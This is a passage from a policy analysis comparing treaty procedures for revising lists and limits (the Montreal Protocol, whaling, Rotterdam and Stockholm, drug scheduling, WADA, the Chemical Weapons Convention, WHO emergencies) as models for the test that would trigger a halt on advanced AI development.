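Governments could also wait to accept any obligations until they agree on a definition. Since 2014, more than a hundred states have been discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention (Reuters, 2026). The talks, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, require consensus.

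By the end of 2025 the states still disagreed about basic terms. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes two of the disputes. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted the definition to cover only "lethal" weapons. Most states wanted to drop the word, partly because it might exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, while most others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues trace these apparently technical disagreements to the states' interests in which weapons a future agreement would leave out.

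On 4 September 2026 an expert group of the member states adopted by consensus a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems that requires all three functions and refers to loss of life. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, had described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components, but the final version has components "operating together". The chair said that this meant the same thing, but the legal scholar Aurel Sari doubted it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Under the older wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon if the battery could fire without it. Sari argued that in a network where different sensors and computers take turns at each step, nobody may be able to say in advance which combination counts. A generality trigger would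 raise a similar question if several specialised models together matched human abilities but none did so alone.

The states that agreed on the words also kept their own readings of them. Turkey said it considered the description merely descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. At the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. In November the conference gave states two years to work on an international instrument. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that the decision says "elaborate" because some states had objected to "negotiate".

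Twelve years of talks have therefore produced a description but no new binding limits. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that countries are already using such weapons. The definition is only one reason for the lack of limits, since Russia and some other states see no need for new rules at all. But a state that wants no treaty can easily draw out the talks for years by arguing over the definition. This is a reason for a halt agreement to accept an imperfect test and include a way to correct it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its lists of chemicals.

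### The price of reinterpretation

These few cases cannot show how often fixed wording fails. They are well known largely because their wording caused trouble, and a clause that everyone reads the same way leaves little record. All but the river dispute concern arms, where governments are unusually secretive and reluctant to let outsiders judge them. States more often accept arbitration in economic treaties.

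Within those limits, fixing a number narrowed the argument about nuclear tests to a technical question that better measurements could answer, though it did not end the argument. No measurement could settle the argument about missile defence, and each government decided for itself what the treaty meant. The larger powers could usually do this because no one could overrule them. A state with the leading AI laboratory would be in a similar position.

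Fixed wording did make the American reinterpretation easy to see, because anyone could compare the 1985 claim with the unchanged text and with what officials had said in 1972. The reinterpretation led to a long fight in Congress and tighter conditions on the administration's next arms treaty, and the programme stayed within the narrow reading anyway. If an expert body had been allowed to rewrite the definition, the same change might have gone through as a routine technical update.

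Much of the political damage from reinterpreting the treaty, however, came from a legislature that controlled the budget and could question officials in public. A government without such a legislature would have less to fear. Leaving openly also did less damage than reinterpreting, since the treaty allowed withdrawal on six months' notice. Any change to the text needed both governments' consent, so an administration that thought the limits outdated and could not persuade the other side had to live with them, reinterpret them or leave.

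## The Montreal Protocol: states vote on limits after expert assessment

A large enough majority of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties can change its limits for everybody, whereas the United States could change the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty only if the other side agreed. Companies once used the ozone-destroying chemicals the Protocol covers in refrigerators, fire extinguishers and pesticides, so every change in the limits cost somebody money. The parties still adjusted the limits at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

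### From expert report to binding limit

Article 6 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), as amended, requires the parties to assess their control measures at least every four years. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts in science, the environment, technology and economics. The parties decide who sits on the panels and what the panels study. The panels report within a year but do not vote on the limits.

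Under Article 2(9), the parties can use these assessments to adjust how much of a controlled substance each country may produce or consume, and by what date. They can also adjust its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of CFC-11, one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) the treaty first set out to reduce. For example, the refrigerant HCFC-22 has a potential of 0.055, so 1,000 tonnes of it count as 55 tonnes of CFC-11.

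The parties get six months' notice of a proposed adjustment and may vote on it only "as a last resort", if they cannot reach consensus. An adopted adjustment binds every party, so one that cannot accept it can avoid it only by leaving the Protocol. The new figures take effect six months after the United Nations circulates a formal notice, unless the parties set another date.

Issuing the notice also takes time. The parties adopted one set of changes on 7 December 1995, and the United Nations issued its notice on 5 February 1996, so most of the changes took effect six months later, on 5 August, as the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995) record. The changes of 1990, 1992 and 2018 took between seven and ten months from adoption to legal effect. Including the six months before the meeting, the process takes roughly 13 to 16 months, or longer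 if the proposal has to wait for a new expert assessment.

### Who can block a change

*The London Amendment* (1990), published by the Ozone Secretariat, replaced the original requirement that a two-thirds majority also account for at least half of total consumption. The two-thirds majority must now include a majority of the developing countries that qualify for easier terms under Article 5 and a majority of the other parties. Either group can therefore block a change, regardless of how much it consumes.

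The difference could be important in a halt treaty. Suppose there are 12 parties, three of them have leading AI laboratories, and one of those three has 55% of the computing power. If the treaty weighted votes by computing power, as the 1987 text weighted them by consumption, that state could block a new test that the other 11 wanted. Under a version of the London rule, a new test would need eight votes, including two of the three leading states and five of the other nine. The largest state could then block the test only with help from another leading state or from four of the other nine. It would probably prefer the 1987 rule and might refuse to join without it.

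The original treaty also made one planned cut hard to cancel. The text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, required countries to halve their use of CFCs unless a two-thirds majority, representing at least two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. For other adjustments, the majority had to represent only half of consumption. Under the present Article 2(9), the same majority can raise or lower a limit.

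The parties seem never to have voted on adjustments. Kemp (2014), in *Framework for the Future*, reported that they had passed every decision by consensus, which covers six of the seven rounds of adjustments. They still seemed reluctant in 2023, when, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023), they elected members of the treaty's governing bodies by acclamation to avoid a vote.

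Kemp argued that the possibility of a vote encourages compromise, because a state that expects to lose has reason to settle, while one with a veto may hold out until it gets what it wants. The parties to the United Nations climate convention have never agreed on voting rules and work by consensus, and in 2013 Russia held up one of the convention's bodies for two weeks. Kemp's explanation is plausible, but the Protocol's record does not prove it, since governments may have dropped proposals that were likely to face opposition or weakened them until nobody objected. The Protocol's voting rule has also never had to bind a powerful state that voted against a change, as it might have to in a halt treaty.

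### What the parties have adjusted

The table gives the main changes at each of the seven meetings. Halons are firefighting chemicals, methyl bromide is a pesticide, and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) were introduced as less damaging substitutes for CFCs.

| Meeting | Main adjustments |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs and halons to reach zero by 2000, where the 1987 text had only halved CFCs |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Halons to reach zero by 1994 and CFCs by 1996 in developed countries |
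| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide to reach zero by 2010 in developed countries; its ozone-depleting potential lowered from 0.7 to 0.6 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide to reach zero by 2005 in developed countries and 2015 in developing ones |
| Beijing, 1999 | Production of CFCs and halons for developing countries' basic needs to end by 2010 |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs to reach zero by 2030 in developing countries instead of 2040, with faster cuts in developed ones |
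| Quito, 2018 | More permitted uses for the last small amounts of HCFCs |

Most of these changes tightened the limits, and some did so very quickly. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) includes a promise to review the CFC schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up. At the 1992 meeting, the parties brought the end date forward by four years.

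The 2007 change took some bargaining, with six proposals from governments ranging from Norway to Mauritania, according to *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer*. Developing countries accepted a phase-out ten years earlier than before, and in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* the parties decided that the Protocol's fund should cover all the agreed extra costs. The governments had to settle who would pay, which went beyond the experts' estimates of what was possible.

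The closest precedent for correcting a measurement is the new figure for methyl bromide in the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The correction hardly affected anyone's obligations, because methyl bromide is the only substance in its annex and its limits in developed countries are percentages of what each country used in 1991. A country that used 1,000 tonnes in 1991 and 750 tonnes ten years later has cut its use by a quarter, whether those amounts count as 700 and 525 or as 600 and 450. This may be one reason the parties could agree on the correction.

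Corrections matter more when one limit covers several substances. The parties now limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a later generation of refrigerants, as a group, and weight each one by how much it warms the climate. A tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of HFC-32 as 675. Suppose a country's limit is based on its past use of HFC-134a, and it has since switched to HFC-32. If the parties raised the figure for HFC-32 to 800, the country could use about 16% less of it under the same limit. A country that still used only HFC-134a would see no change. Reweighting the tests in an AI annex would likewise move some companies' models closer to the pass mark and others further away, even if the testers' reasons were purely technical.

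The 2018 adjustment loosened the rules. Developed countries had to stop using HCFCs by 2020, apart from 0.5% of their baseline to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners until 2030. The treaty's technology panel then reported a continuing need for HCFCs in laboratories, fire protection and a few other uses, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2*. The parties let countries use the 0.5% for fire equipment, rocket engines and sprays for burns too. They also gave themselves the power to permit further uses they agree are essential, with no fixed maximum.

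These changes took effect on 21 June 2019 (Ozone Secretariat, *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*), about six months before the limit would have reached zero. The parties had agreed in 2007 to consider exemptions, the experts had described specific needs, and the 0.5% stayed the same, so this was less like moving the goalposts than the timing alone suggests. Those reasons give less support to the open-ended power to permit essential uses, because future meetings decide what it covers.

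### New substances need ratification

An adjustment can change the figures for a substance that the Protocol already controls. Adding a substance, even one that plainly damages ozone, requires an amendment under Article 2(10), and the amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. The parties agreed in 1999 to control bromochloromethane, but the amendment came into force only in 2002, according to UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*.

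The Kigali Amendment of 2016 went further by extending the treaty to HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases but do not threaten the ozone layer. Companies had adopted them as replacements for HCFCs. The amendment, published in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer* (2019), came into force in January 2019 for the states that had ratified it. By November 2026, 176 parties had ratified it and 22 had not, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. Those 22 have no HFC limits under the treaty ten years after the Kigali meeting, whereas the 2007 adjustment needed no ratification.

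*Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, warns that amended treaties risk splitting into different sets of obligations for different members. The London Amendment discourages this through trade. If a state has not accepted the limits on a substance, the parties treat it as if it had never joined the Protocol when trading that substance, which can lead to a ban on the trade. A halt treaty could similarly restrict exports of AI chips to states that refuse an amended test. The Protocol's parties have delayed this pressure on states that have not accepted the Kigali Amendment, since the ban on trading HFCs with them starts only in 2033.

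The Protocol lists its chemicals by name, so the boundary between an adjustment and an amendment is fairly clear. Even so, the parties failed in 2024 to settle a question about HFC isomers that the treaty does not explicitly list, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2024). Isomers are molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement. Parties to a halt treaty could find it much harder to agree on whether a benchmark with new puzzles and a different time limit is still the test they accepted.

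### Exemptions for methyl bromide

The parties can also relax a limit without adjusting it. Developed countries had to stop using methyl bromide in 2005, except for uses that the parties agree are "critical". The exception originally covered "critical agricultural uses", but the parties dropped the word "agricultural" in 1997. The limits have never covered methyl bromide that countries use to treat goods in quarantine or before shipment.

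Growers of strawberries, tomatoes and other crops argued that the alternatives were not ready or cost too much. According to Pick-upau's *Governments Agree to Accelerated*, an account of the 2007 meeting, the parties exempted more than 16,000 tonnes for 2005, the year the limit reached zero, and more than 9,100 tonnes for 2007. At the 2007 meeting they exempted just over 4,600 tonnes more.

The phase-out did not fail completely, because the exemptions fell quickly and each one needed the approval of all the parties. They also let the treaty keep its target of zero while farmers changed their methods. But anyone who looked only at the limit would have thought that ordinary farm use had ended in 2005. If negotiators made a generality trigger difficult to revise, governments might ask for exemptions instead, perhaps for medical research or national defence.

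Such exemptions would be more dangerous in a halt treaty, because a single exempted training run could produce the system that the halt was meant to prevent. A small exemption under the Montreal Protocol does limited harm, because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of chemicals that countries release.

### How well the procedure would carry over

The parties to the Protocol disagree about costs and dates, but they can all use the same unit and compare what countries report with atmospheric measurements. For HFC-23, a by-product of making other chemicals, reported and estimated emissions are 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes below the atmospheric figure, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The experts can detect this gap, though they have not explained it. Parties to a halt treaty would have no similar outside measurement of a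 system's generality and would depend on tests that a developer might have trained its model to fail.

The long record of tightening is also weaker evidence than it seems. The voting rule makes it as easy to loosen a limit as to tighten one, so the tightening must have come mostly from what governments wanted. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and phasing out the older products became easier as the substitutes improved. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and that the development of lower-warming alternatives has accelerated.

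With AI, the cost of stopping is more likely to rise as companies invest more in the systems that a halt would catch. No obvious substitute would earn a developer as much as a generally intelligent system. The same voting rule could therefore lead to repeated adjustments that make the test harder to meet. States without leading laboratories might resist this, but if there were enough of them, they could instead use the rule to bring the halt forward.

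Some parts of a generality trigger would still suit adjustment. Pass marks, time limits and human comparison scores are figures for tests that the parties have already accepted, much like the amounts and dates in the Protocol. The experts would publish their reasons for a change before the states voted on it, so everyone could see when a government voted against the evidence. Changing the treaty's concept of general AI should require an amendment, since it would be closer to what the parties did at Kigali.

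It is harder to decide which procedure should cover new tests. If negotiators copied the Protocol strictly, a new test would need ratification, as a new chemical does. That took more than two years for bromochloromethane, and many AI tests would stop being useful sooner. A workable compromise would be to list the abilities that matter, such as learning from experience, in the main text and let the parties replace the test for each ability by adjustment. The parties could then retire a leaked set of puzzles, but they would need an amendment to stop testing for learning. They would also need shorter notice periods, because an ordinary adjustment takes 13 to 16 months, more than twice as long as ARC-AGI-3 lasted.

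States should not use the adjustment procedure to decide whether a particular system has passed the test. They would then be voting on a named company's product, under the same kind of pressure that the growers put on their governments over methyl bromide, and with much more money at stake.

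## Treaties that revise their own lists: whaling, chemicals, drugs and doping

An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol binds even the governments that voted against it. Other treaties let a government that disagrees block the change for everyone, or exempt itself. The regimes for whaling, hazardous chemicals, drugs, doping and chemical weapons all have lists or limits that can change without a new treaty. Hazardous chemicals fall under two treaties with different voting rules, the Rotterdam Convention on trade and the Stockholm Convention on pollutants that persist in the environment. These cases are useful because their rules differ so sharply, but they are not a representative sample and cannot establish how often any rule works.

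| Regime | Who proposes a change | Who decides | Who can escape it | What happened when a change was costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling | Member governments | Three quarters of votes cast | Any government that objects in time | A ban passed 25–7 in 1982 and four governments objected |
| Rotterdam | Expert committee | All parties, by consensus | No opt-out, but any party can block | White asbestos still unlisted in 2025 |
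| Stockholm | Expert committee | Consensus, or three quarters of votes cast | Parties that opt out or reserve the right to ratify | India lost a vote in 2015 but was not bound |
| Drugs (1961 treaty) | World Health Organization experts | Majority of a 53-state commission | No opt-out | Cannabis moved 27–25 in 2020, after two postponements |
| Doping | World Anti-Doping Agency | The agency, unless two thirds of governments object | Governments, but not athletes | A heart drug banned in 2016 led to many disputed positive tests |
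| Chemical weapons | Any party | Approval by silence, or a conference vote | Nobody | Novichok nerve agents added in 2019, 21 months after an attack |

### Whaling: any government can object

The International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) has a Schedule of protected species, seasons and catch limits. Each member government has one vote, and amending the Schedule requires three quarters of the votes cast. Amendments must be based on scientific findings but also take the whaling industry's interests into account. A government has 90 days to object. If one does, the others get at least 90 more days to object, and the amendment then binds every government that hasn't objected.

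The extra time lets more countries join an objection. One amendment to the whaling rules closed the last area where whalers could still kill blue whales. Japan objected to it in 1964 and Norway followed in December, according to a circular in the Marine Mammal Commission's treaty collection. The Soviet Union also objected but later withdrew its objection.

The right to object also weakened limits before anyone used it, because a quota that the whaling countries rejected would have restrained only the others. For the 1964–65 Antarctic season, scientists advised a quota of 4,000 "blue whale units". The Commission could not agree on a figure, so the whaling countries agreed among themselves on 8,000, though they caught only about 7,000.

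The unit equated one blue whale with two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, so the quota did nothing to steer fleets away from the rarest species. The Commission abandoned the unit in 1972. An AI annex that averaged its test scores would have a similar flaw, since a high score in mathematics could offset a complete inability to learn from experience.

In July 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. That was one vote more than the three-quarters majority required. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, as the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* records, and the ban came into force for everyone else in February 1983. Peru withdrew its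 objection that July in return for keeping its quota for another year, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States had threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway has kept its objection and has hunted whales commercially under it since 1993.

The ban still ended most commercial whaling, so a rule can work even when a state opts out. But the pressure on Japan came from a stronger state outside the whaling business. In a halt treaty, the state that opts out might be the one that usually applies such pressure.

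Japan also used an exemption in Article VIII, which lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and choose the number itself. Australia sued in 2010 over a Japanese programme with planned annual catches of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. In March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4.

The judges considered whether the programme's design and catches were reasonable for its stated aims. They did not define scientific research, and they accepted that the programme broadly involved some. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under the programme but could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales. It had also given little attention to non-lethal methods. The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

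Judges could examine a "safety research" exemption in a halt treaty in the same way, by comparing the size of a training run with what the research needs. But the whaling case, like the San Juan River dispute, took almost four years, and the hunt continued in the meantime. Japan then started a smaller research programme and excluded disputes over marine life from the court's jurisdiction. In 2019 it left the Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

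The three-quarters rule has also made the ban very hard to lift. Under the 1982 amendment, the Commission was to complete a full assessment of whale stocks by 1990 and review catch limits. Its scientists developed a cautious method for calculating quotas, and when the Commission did not adopt it in 1993, the chairman of its Scientific Committee resigned. Governments accepted the method a year later but have never used it to set a commercial quota. Many now oppose whaling on principle. In 2018 Japan's proposal to resume commercial hunting lost by 27 votes to 41, One Green Planet reported. It needed 51 of those 68 votes to pass.

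Membership affected the outcome too. The Commission began as a "whaler's club" of 14 nations and now has 88 members, according to Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026). Many of the governments that voted in 1982 had joined only a few years earlier and had no whaling industry. If any state could join a halt treaty and vote on its tests, countries without AI laboratories could become the majority and keep an easy test after the experts had found a better one.

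### Hazardous chemicals: consensus or a vote

Under the Rotterdam Convention, listing a chemical in Annex III does not ban it, but exporters may ship it only if the importing country consents. An expert committee checks whether governments in at least two regions have restricted a chemical in ways that meet the treaty's criteria, and recommends listing if they have. All the parties must then agree to list it.

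In 2006 the parties agreed that chrysotile, or white asbestos, met the criteria, but they have never agreed to list it. Canada and Ukraine were among the countries blocking it in 2011 (Insurance Journal, 2011). By 2023 the opponents were Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan, according to Kazan-Allen's *UN Convention Defiled*. Canada had dropped its opposition and banned asbestos at home, but an objection from any other party could still block the listing. At the latest conference, in May 2025, six parties opposed the listing and the question moved to the next meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). The parties plan to hold that meeting in Panama in April 2027.

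The 2025 conference considered ten chemicals and listed two. One was the pesticide carbosulfan, which the parties had accepted as meeting the criteria at their eighth meeting, in 2017. According to the draft report of the conference (Rotterdam Convention, 2025), several governments objected to listing some of the others because they worried that farmers had no affordable alternatives. Brazil added that private certification schemes automatically ban pesticides once they are on the list. A finding can therefore have consequences for a country beyond those the treaty requires. In the AI case, investors might abandon a company as soon as a treaty body found its system generally intelligent, even if the halt were brief.

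For five of the eight blocked chemicals, some objectors also disputed that the criteria had been met. A government that dislikes the consequences of a finding has a reason to contest the finding itself. Attempts to change the rules have failed. In 2023 several parties proposed a new annex for the blocked chemicals, which would bind only the countries that ratified it, but they narrowly missed the required three-quarters majority. In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed letting the conference drop any item it had not settled after three meetings, according to HEJSupport's *Outcomes of the Triple Conference of the Parties to the Chemical Conventions*. That would have let the states that block a listing also remove it from the agenda.

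The Stockholm Convention also uses an expert committee and tries for consensus, but if consensus fails, three quarters of the parties voting can list a chemical. The parties first voted this way in 2015, when India opposed a ban on pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative and pesticide. The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Toxic pesticide globally banned after UN negotiations* reported 94 votes for the ban, two against and eight abstentions. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Triple Cops* put the votes in favour at 90, but either count was well above the threshold. India could not block the ban for others, but the vote did not bind India, which had declared when it joined that new listings would apply to it only if it ratified them.

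The pesticide chlorpyrifos allows a direct comparison because the parties to both treaties considered it at a joint conference in 2025. They agreed to eliminate it under the Stockholm Convention, but could not agree under the Rotterdam Convention even to require consent before shipping it. Temporary exemptions, which softened the Stockholm ban, and small differences in the treaties' membership may explain part of this. Still, the passage of the stricter measure and the failure of the milder one are hard to explain without the voting rules.

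### Drugs: a majority of one

The United Nations drug treaty of 1961 sorts drugs into schedules with different controls. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends changes on the advice of an expert committee. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, then votes on them by simple majority. The Commission can accept or reject a recommendation but cannot write its own version. Its decision binds every party to the treaty. A government that disagrees can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council for a review but cannot opt out.

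Cannabis had been in Schedule IV, for especially harmful drugs with little medical value, since 1961. WHO's experts did not complete a full review of it until 2018, by which time several countries had approved medicines made from the plant. The experts recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV but keeping it in Schedule I, which still limits its use to medicine and science. The Commission postponed the vote twice. On 2 December 2020 it approved the removal by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. It adopted none of WHO's other recommendations on cannabis.

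If one government had switched from yes to no, the vote would have tied and the recommendation would have failed. Even the actual vote would have fallen short under the separate 1971 treaty on psychotropic substances, which requires two thirds of the Commission's members, or 36 states. With margins this small, a halt could depend on which countries happened to hold seats that year.

The outdated listing lasted so long mainly because nobody had to review it. The lack of an opt-out also does not guarantee compliance. Bolivia left the treaty in 2012 and rejoined the next year with a reservation that allows coca leaf chewing. Canada stayed in the treaty but legalised recreational cannabis in 2018, which the treaty forbids.

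### Doping: changes that stand unless most governments object

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and sports organisations run jointly, publishes a new Prohibited List every year, usually by October, and the list takes effect in January. WADA can add a substance that meets two of three criteria: the substance can improve performance, it may endanger health, and its use violates the "spirit of sport".

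Governments receive the changes under a 2005 convention of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. They have 45 days to object, and a change stands unless two thirds of the parties (127 of 190) do so. A government that objects can keep to the old list, but this does little for its athletes, who must follow WADA's list under the rules of their own sports. An opt-out from a halt treaty could be limited in a similar way. If chip suppliers and cloud providers wrote the current test into their contracts, a company could face restrictions even though its government had objected.

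WADA can revise its list quickly, and this has caused problems. It banned meldonium, a heart drug, from January 2016 with about three months' notice. By April more than 100 athletes had tested positive, and some said they had stopped taking the drug before the ban. WADA did not yet know how long traces stayed in the body. It kept the drug on the list but changed its guidance to officials on making findings, advising that athletes with low concentrations in early samples might not be at fault.

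WADA has also faced pressure to change a rule after a famous athlete broke it. The American sprinter Sha'Carri Richardson missed the Tokyo Olympics in 2021 after testing positive for cannabis. WADA agreed to review the drug's status and decided a year later to keep it banned during competition. A review after a disputed finding need not change the standard to suit the violator, particularly if it leaves that finding in place. However, a government defending its largest AI company would have far more influence over the reviewers than a single athlete.

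### Chemical weapons: a broad ban with a list behind it

If a chemical is not on the Rotterdam list, exporters do not need consent under that treaty to ship it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. This applies whether or not the chemical is listed, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the convention's lists, but it counts as a weapon when somebody releases it to hurt people.

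The Chemical Weapons Convention's three lists, called schedules, are for verification. They determine which chemicals governments must declare and which sites inspectors visit. Changing the treaty's main text takes a special conference at which no party votes against the amendment, and every party that voted for it must then ratify it. Article XV sets out a simpler procedure for the schedules. Any party can propose a change, and the OPCW's director-general has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, then makes a recommendation within 90 days. If the Council supports the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the proposal goes to the next conference of all the parties, which can decide by a two-thirds vote. An approved change binds every party after 180 days.

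The parties first used this procedure successfully after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-developed nerve agents that the schedules did not include. In October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals to Schedule 1, which has the strictest controls. The Council supported the proposal in January 2019, but Russia objected that April.

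Russia had made its own proposal, covering five groups of chemicals. The Council voted it down in February, after OPCW staff found that the fifth group did not meet the written criteria for Schedule 1. Russia dropped that group in September, according to McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. On 27 November the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, gives 7 June 2020 as the date they took effect.

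Without the Russian objection, the first proposal could have taken effect in about October 2019, so the objection delayed it by roughly eight months. Russia also got most of its own list adopted. But the written criteria gave the other parties a reason to refuse the fifth group, and Russia could not hold out indefinitely because the conference could vote. The delay also did less harm than it would have under a treaty with only a list, because using a Novichok to kill someone was already illegal. It mainly affected what states had to declare and what inspectors could check.

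Anti-doping rules have a similar safeguard. In 2003 a coach sent American officials a syringe containing THG, a steroid that chemists had designed to escape detection. No list named it, but the rules also covered substances related to the listed steroids, so sports authorities could still ban athletes who had used it.

### Using the same design for a generality trigger

A halt treaty could put its prohibition in the main text, for example by banning further training of any system that "matches skilled adults across most cognitive tasks", whether or not it has passed a particular test. The tests in the annex would then determine which systems inspectors must examine. A company that trained its model to fail one of these tests would gain much less, because the treaty body could still find that the model met the description in the main text. A state that blocked the addition of a new test, as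 Russia for a while blocked the listing of the Novichok agents, would not make its companies' systems lawful.

This design mainly corrects tests that miss systems they should catch. To deal with tests that catch too much, the treaty could require a short pause and an inspection when a system passes, with a full halt only if the body then found that the system matched the concept. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets a laboratory hold small amounts of a Schedule 1 agent for medical research or protection if it follows the controls. With a pause first, a developer whose system passed because of a leaked benchmark might lose several weeks instead of its project. But the parties would have to set a deadline for the finding, or the developer's government could drag out the inspection.

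Broad wording also leaves more to interpret. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement". CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) notes that negotiators left that term ambiguous so that everyone could agree on the text. States spent years arguing over whether it allowed police to spray chemicals that act on the brain. In 2021 the parties decided by vote that it did not. States could likewise argue again over the meaning of "most cognitive tasks" with each new AI system.

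Deciding who makes the finding is harder. When the parties gave OPCW staff the power to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, Russia called the decision illegitimate and Syria refused a visa to the head of the investigation team. The next year, Russia and China opposed a budget that paid for the team, but the budget passed by 106 votes to 19, with 17 abstentions. Those investigators could at least look for chemical traces and injured people. An inspector deciding whether an unlisted AI system is generally intelligent would have less physical evidence, and would need enough authority to halt a powerful country's leading project based on a contested judgment.

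## WHO emergency declarations: one official decides on expert advice

WHO's director-general already makes contested judgments of roughly this kind when deciding whether a disease outbreak is an international emergency. The power comes from the International Health Regulations, binding rules that nearly every country has accepted. Governments wrote the definition of an emergency into the Regulations in 2005 and have not changed it since. In the terms used for a generality trigger, the Regulations fix the concept and delegate the finding to the director-general.

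### From outbreak to declaration

Article 1 of the Regulations defines a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths, so someone has to judge whether each part applies.

Governments have a more specific test for what they must report to WHO. Annex 2 sets out four questions: whether the event has a serious effect on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on trade or travel. A government that answers yes to at least two must notify WHO within 24 hours, as *Global Public Health Security* explains. It must also report any case of smallpox, SARS,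 wild polio or a new type of human influenza.

Haustein and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested how consistently officials apply Annex 2. They sent ten invented events to the 193 national offices responsible for reporting, and 74% replied. For the six events that most offices thought they should report, median agreement was 80%. For the other four it was 55%, so the offices were almost evenly divided. AI systems close to a generality threshold would also be hard cases, and a short list of questions might not settle whether they cross it.

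WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an emergency, and must consider Annex 2, the scientific evidence, information from the affected country and the advice of an Emergency Committee. No set of answers to the questions in Annex 2 forces a declaration. The director-general picks the committee's members from a roster of experts and should include at least one nominated by the affected country. That country can put its case to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting.

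Under Article 12, the director-general consults the affected government. If they agree that there is an emergency, the director-general can declare it and then ask the committee what countries should do about it. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee must first advise on whether there is an emergency. The director-general makes the final decision either way. A government that disputes it can take the matter to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states.

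After a declaration, the director-general issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers. The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice", and they expire after three months unless the director-general renews them.

### Nine declarations

| Date | Emergency | Position of the committee |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | H1N1 swine flu | In favour |
| 5 May 2014 | Polio | In favour |
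| 8 August 2014 | Ebola in West Africa | In favour, unanimously |
| 1 February 2016 | Birth defects and nerve disorders suspected to come from Zika virus | In favour |
| 17 July 2019 | Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | In favour, after three refusals |
| 30 January 2020 | COVID-19 | In favour, a week after it had split |
| 23 July 2022 | Mpox | Nine against, six in favour |
| 14 August 2024 | A new variant of mpox in Africa | In favour |
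| 17 May 2026 | Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | Met two days later and agreed |

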